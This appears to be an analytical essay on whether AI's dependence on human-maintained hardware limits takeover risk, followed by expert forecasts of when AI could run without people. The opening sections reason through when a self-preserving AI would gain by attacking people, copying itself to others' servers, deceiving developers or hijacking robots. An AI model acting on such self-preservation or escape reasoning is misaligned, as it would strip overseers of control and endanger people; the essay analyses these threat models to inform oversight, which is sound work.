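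An AI might want to keep running but expect people to stop it. Let p be the chance that it could keep itself running if people were gone, and q the chance that it will keep running if it leaves them alone. An AI that cared only about continuing to run would have a reason to attack only if p were greater than q. AI Impacts gives good reasons to think that p is very low at present, perhaps close to zero. But its argument also requires q to be reasonably high, and developers regularly retire and replace old models. If p were 5% and q were 50%, the AI would be foolish to attack. But if it expected its developer to delete it next week and q were 1%, it would have little to lose by attacking.

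The AI would usually have less destructive options, such as copying itself to someone else's servers, which would raise q without harming anyone who maintained those servers. But these options still threaten human control, and the AI's dependence on hardware gives it no reason to avoid them as long as people keep the new servers running too.

An AI's dependence on people does not limit the threat if a person is making the decisions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the dangers that experts worry about into people losing control of AI and people using it as a weapon. The dependence argument applies only to the loss of control. A terrorist group that used an AI to plan an attack would not care whether the AI survived, and the AI might have no say. People have fought wars throughout history even though they depend on one another for almost everything.

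### Waiting for the robots

An AI that understood its dependence and wanted to survive could also wait until it no longer needed people. Richards and colleagues accept that their argument would fail once machines ran AI's whole supply chain. They think this is a long way off, partly because robots are improving much more slowly than software. They also expect each major step towards full automation to provide a "checkpoint", a chance for people to intervene.

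Checkpoints are a good idea, but they work only if somebody is prepared to stop. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a deceptive AI gets people to provide the infrastructure it needs. Governments and companies are eager to build robot factories, so the AI doesn't have to build a chip factory in secret. People would notice an AI learning to make chips, as AI Impacts says, but they might well have asked it to, and the companies involved would be making money from the results. People could then easily see the automation without learning anything about what the AI intended to do with it.

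RAND warns that a software update might be enough to make millions of robots in ordinary use serve a hostile AI. If so, an AI could wait for companies to sell enough robots and then take them over, instead of building its own workforce. The robots would also have to be good enough to do the work, and they are not yet.

The AI might not have to wait for complete automation either. It would need only enough machines to keep the power on and build the rest before its hardware wore out. By the earlier estimate, at least half of a large cluster's GPUs might last a year without repairs, given power and cooling. The power supply would have more spare capacity if nobody else was using it, and the AI could use stocks of fuel and spare parts people left behind. A commenter on AI Impacts' post complains that the post overlooks obvious partial solutions like these because it never seriously considers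 the problem from the AI's point of view.

The commenter has a point, but the power grid is a bigger difficulty than stocks of GPUs because it would probably fail much sooner. Robots that couldn't repair power lines in time would never be able to build a chip factory. For an AI in 2026, waiting would be much more sensible than risking everything on the equipment people left behind.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests asking how a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would eventually become self-sufficient. If a current model tried to take over, it would presumably take steps toward self-sufficiency, and people could watch for them. Dependence may not stop an AI from seeking power, but it gives people some idea of what the AI would have to do next.

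### Who could switch AI off

People who maintain hardware can also stop maintaining it or turn it off. A developer can withdraw its model, a cloud company can close the developer's account, a data-centre operator can disconnect the servers, and an electricity company can cut off the building. Governments can order any of these companies to do so. The technicians, miners and lorry drivers could stop working, but they would have to organize first, and for most of them the effects would take months or years to reach a data centre.

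In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. OpenAI cooperated, and few Italian businesses relied on ChatGPT at the time. Stopping an AI that resisted shutdown would be harder, especially if it had copied itself to servers in several countries, because an electricity company in one country can't cut power to a data centre in another.

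*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers ways to counter an AI that had spread around the world, including shutting down the entire internet. Egypt's government did this on a national scale in 2011, cutting off almost all internet access for five days during mass protests, and the OECD estimated the direct cost at about $90 million. A worldwide shutdown today would cost vastly more, and it would interrupt hospitals, payments and food deliveries as well as the AI.

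Nobody has clearly decided who would give the order, either. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* says that governments have no common framework for dealing with a loss of control, and that experts disagree on which warning signs to look for. Early detection depends largely on the developers, with little independent checking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what was happening and recommend a response to the president. Exercises like this can expose gaps in a plan, though people may behave differently when real hospitals would lose their computers.

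The longer companies and governments rely on AI, the more harm switching it off will do. If an AI runs a country's payments, hospital records and deliveries, people will suffer within hours of losing it, but if they stopped making new chips, the AI might not be affected for months. In a dispute, the side that can hold out longer has the advantage. People clearly have that advantage now, because most of the economy could still manage without AI. They might not have it in a decade or two, even if AI still needed tens of millions of them.

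*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who think "gradual disempowerment" is more likely than a sudden takeover. They expect AI to improve in small steps and to do more and more things better than people, so that people steadily lose influence over the economy, culture and government. This could happen without any AI being hostile or making a sudden leap in ability.

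The dependence argument does not address this possibility, because the people AI needs survive. The argument may even help explain why people would fail to notice the danger. A company could replace its managers with AI and keep its repair crews, and a government could do the same with its officials. The repair crews would still be necessary and could still refuse to work. But if their wages, food and medical care all came through systems that AI ran, they would need great determination to turn those systems off.

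## Forecasts and expert surveys

How long people keep their advantage over AI depends partly on when AI systems can learn on the job as people do and when they can maintain their own hardware. Nobody knows when either will happen, and informed people's estimates differ by decades.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools with language models for producing his show. He concluded that big companies have been slow to use the models because the models lack some basic abilities, not because managers are stodgy. In a summary quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck". Transformer reports that he did not expect a solution within the next few years.

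In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he also gives even odds that by 2028 AI will do taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager, and that by 2032 it will learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does.

People at Anthropic were more optimistic. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. They may have seen unpublished results, but their company also benefits when people expect rapid progress. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away from a solution. He was less hopeful about products. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) reports his view that agents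 able to work like an employee or intern would take about a decade.

As of late 2026, Douglas's prediction looks wrong if "solved" means that a general-purpose model keeps updating its weights from what it encounters in use without losing old skills. The 2026 experiments still caused a lot of forgetting, or avoided it by teaching the model very little. On a looser reading, he could point to Cursor's frequent retraining and to models that improved at chess by writing their own files. The word "satisfying" is too vague to decide between these readings. Amodei gave no date, so his remark can't be proven wrong. Patel's view has held up so far, but eighteen months is too short to test a claim about the next few years fully.

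In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also noted that AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be a waste if a humanlike learner were close, since it could pick up Excel at work. The spending is fair evidence that the companies were not counting on having such a learner soon, but they might also have wanted the revenue from better Excel skills in the meantime.

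### What researchers said about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of its community. The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

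In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, as reported in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025). That headline goes further than the result, because the question was about a method and not a date. A researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea next year. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is closer, though "current AI approaches" is broader than language models. It is unclear whether a language model with a new kind of memory would count as a current approach.

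The 76% may not represent the views of all 475 respondents either, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% chose embodied AI, while a little over 55% chose reasoning. AAAI warns about this self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI.

In the same survey, about 62% of respondents thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning the older kind based on explicit rules and logic. Since then, GPT-6 Astra, a language model, has challenged that view by beating the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. A defender of the majority view could reply that puzzle games are only a small part of reasoning, or that the programs such models write are symbolic techniques. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the view of the 76% as settled.

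### Ten years or fifty

Predictions about self-maintenance differ even more. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Part of the gap concerns how fast robot production could grow. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Subtracting that from his median suggests, very roughly, that he expects the prototype in 30 to 40 years. Cotra asked whether they should extrapolate the growth if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted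 that manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it starts.

The table extrapolates from the estimated 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025. It gives the year when total production would pass each number, assuming no robot ever wears out.

| Robots needed | Production doubles every year | Production doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2032 | 2038 |
| 100 million | 2037 | 2048 |
| 1 billion | 2041 | 2054 |

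Cotra thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which fits her forecast if robot production doubles every year. If it needed 100 million, they would arrive a year or so later than she forecasts. At the same growth rate, even a billion robots would arrive before the earliest date Lee finds plausible, so his doubts must be mostly about whether production will grow that fast and whether the robots will be good enough.

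Repair costs affect both. Suppose each robot worked for only a week and nobody could fix it. Keeping 3 million in service would take 156 million new ones a year, and production that doubled yearly would not reach the required level until 2039 instead of 2032. But Lee argues that such robots would not be economically viable, so companies would have no reason to keep doubling production.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether one kind of robot will learn many jobs. Cotra expects the automation of physical work to follow the history of software, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately and then language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Robots that can learn many jobs would matter for the many suppliers upstream of a chip factory, where few companies would pay to automate each small task separately. Lee expects companies to keep pairing specialized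 machines with human helpers because that will be cheaper for most jobs.

Cotra argues that anyone who could automate the skilled work in a chip factory would profit, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee wonders whether workers are what limits output. He guesses that factories have already automated most routine tasks and that what remains is mostly tacit knowledge. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once machines could do the work, partly because AI companies could take over slow suppliers' work themselves. That is a strong assumption, because the industry also depends on mines and power lines.

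Her forecast also includes a second route, in which very capable AI invents tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. If she gave robots a 40% chance of success within ten years and this route an independent 20%, the combined chance would be 1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 52%. These figures are only illustrative, since she doesn't divide her forecast this way and the two routes would not be independent, but they show how someone could be fairly doubtful about robots and still agree with her. Lee thinks clever enough AI would probably find a way eventually, though it might take decades. He compares the problem to building a real bird, which nobody can do even though aeroplanes fly very well.

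Both of them said what they would watch over the next two or three years:

| | Signs of an earlier date | Signs of a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Better robot hands, rising humanoid production, machines of any kind taking over more steps in making AI | No progress in general-purpose robot control, little new automation in chip and power production |
| Lee | Rapid growth in humanoid numbers, with lower costs and easier repairs | Rapid progress in robotics but very few humanoids |

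If specialized machines took over most of the chip supply chain while humanoids remained rare, Cotra would count that as evidence for her forecast and Lee as evidence against it.

### Asking a language model

Yamakawa used difficulty ratings from language models to estimate that complete independence could take more than a century. He first asked ChatGPT which technologies AI and robots would need to last without human help. He then used further dialogue and his own knowledge to expand its ten categories into 21 technologies, from self-repair to communication between AI systems. Finally, he asked language models to rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 to 5 under four conditions: full human support, remote support, no support on Earth, and no support in space.

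The questionnaire defined level 1 as a few months to several years, level 3 as a few decades, and level 5 as possibly more than a century. "More than a century" is therefore the wording of its top option, and no one calculated it from rates of progress in robotics or chipmaking.

Yamakawa ran the exercise five times, with versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. In four runs, the estimated difficulty of every technology rose as human help decreased. For AI working alone on Earth, ChatGPT 3.5 and an earlier ChatGPT 4 run gave estimates of a century or more for many technologies, while the other two gave several decades to a century for nearly all of them. The fifth run used Gemini in much the same set-up as the fourth, but it rated full human support as the hardest condition and space without people as the easiest, with most technologies a few decades away.

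A method that gives opposite answers when repeated does not measure difficulty well. Yamakawa treats the odd result as a possible insight and suggests reasons for it, such as plentiful solar power and the absence of regulations in space. Those reasons are sensible, but there are equally sensible reasons for the usual order, including radiation and the cost of reaching a broken machine. The prompt may have contributed to the problem, because the English version he prints gives identical descriptions of the two conditions without people and mentions facilities in space only in a note.

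Some of the highest ratings were for ethics. The models gave level 5 to following human ethical norms without people around, but an AI would hardly need to do this to outlive people. Self-replication and acquiring resources were also rated among the hardest, and they are more relevant to survival. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions much, though he adds that human forecasts can also lack clear logic. At best, the ratings summarize what people had written about these technologies by the early 2020s.

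### How definitions move the date

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one asks for the first "weakly general" system. Its criteria, set out in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, require a single system that can:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots
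- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms.

None of these items is physical, and only the last involves learning something new. The harder question, about the "first general AI system", requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and tests of expert knowledge and programming, and to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when equipped with suitable robot arms. The model car task is physical, but someone else can supply the arms, parts and electricity.

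In late October 2026, the median on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the harder one. The model car requirement probably accounts for some of the three-year difference, and the longer Turing test might too, since developers don't usually train assistants to pass as human. The middle half of the forecast for the weak question began on 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. This is possible because the question resolves to the day when a qualifying system first became public, even if the judges decide later. Some forecasters evidently thought such a system might already exist.

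A definition of AGI that leaves out physical work can still be much harder to meet than Metaculus's, which includes assembling a model car. For example, it might require a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The system would have to be better than about nine in ten lawyers, accountants and translators, and many of those jobs require learning at work. A forecaster could reasonably expect such a system later than one that meets all of Metaculus's criteria.

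| Milestone | Physical work? | New learning? | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | One video game | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Assembling a model car | Not directly | November 2030 |
| Self-sufficient AI, Cotra | All of it | In effect | By 2036 |
| Self-sufficient AI, Lee | All of it | In effect | About 2076 |

Definitions don't explain all the differences, though. Cotra and Lee are forecasting the same milestone, and their dates are about 40 years apart.

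Metaculus users seem to distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI) from AI that needs no people. Their median forecast is that nearly 40% of the US population covered by employment statistics would still have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% today. Only 28 people had answered that question.

### Few results and shared errors

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes when questions resolve often, as they do in weather forecasting, but hardly any questions about general AI have resolved. One of the few was whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI. OpenAI did not, but a correct forecast on that question is little evidence that someone can predict robot economies.

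The medians also move a lot. In June 2026, the Metaculus date for the weak question was 23 June 2028, and it moved more than nine months earlier in about four months. The date for the harder question moved from February 2033 to November 2030. New models may well have justified these changes, but anyone relying on the June dates would have had to revise their plans by the autumn.

Large samples help less than they seem to. If forecasters' errors are correlated, the variance of their average error is

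σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

where σ² is the variance of one person's error, ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, and n is the number of people. With 1,900 independent forecasters, the typical error of the average would be about 1/44 of an individual's. With a correlation of just 0.25, it would be about half, and adding another million people would hardly reduce it. Forecasters of AI follow the same benchmarks and read the same essays, so some correlation is likely.

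The samples are also not random. Metaculus users choose to forecast AI, AAAI's respondents belong to a research community, and people who think AGI is a silly concept may skip questions about it. Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, but forecasters who gave a high probability could not be rewarded if extinction happened.

Shorter-term forecasts would test the assumptions behind the long-term ones. Cotra and Lee could each give a probability that, by 2029, some company will sell a humanoid robot that runs for 1,000 hours between repairs, or that a chip factory will operate for a month with half its present maintenance staff. Comparing their answers with what happens would show within three years whose view of manual dexterity, repairs and know-how was more accurate, though not when AI could operate without people.
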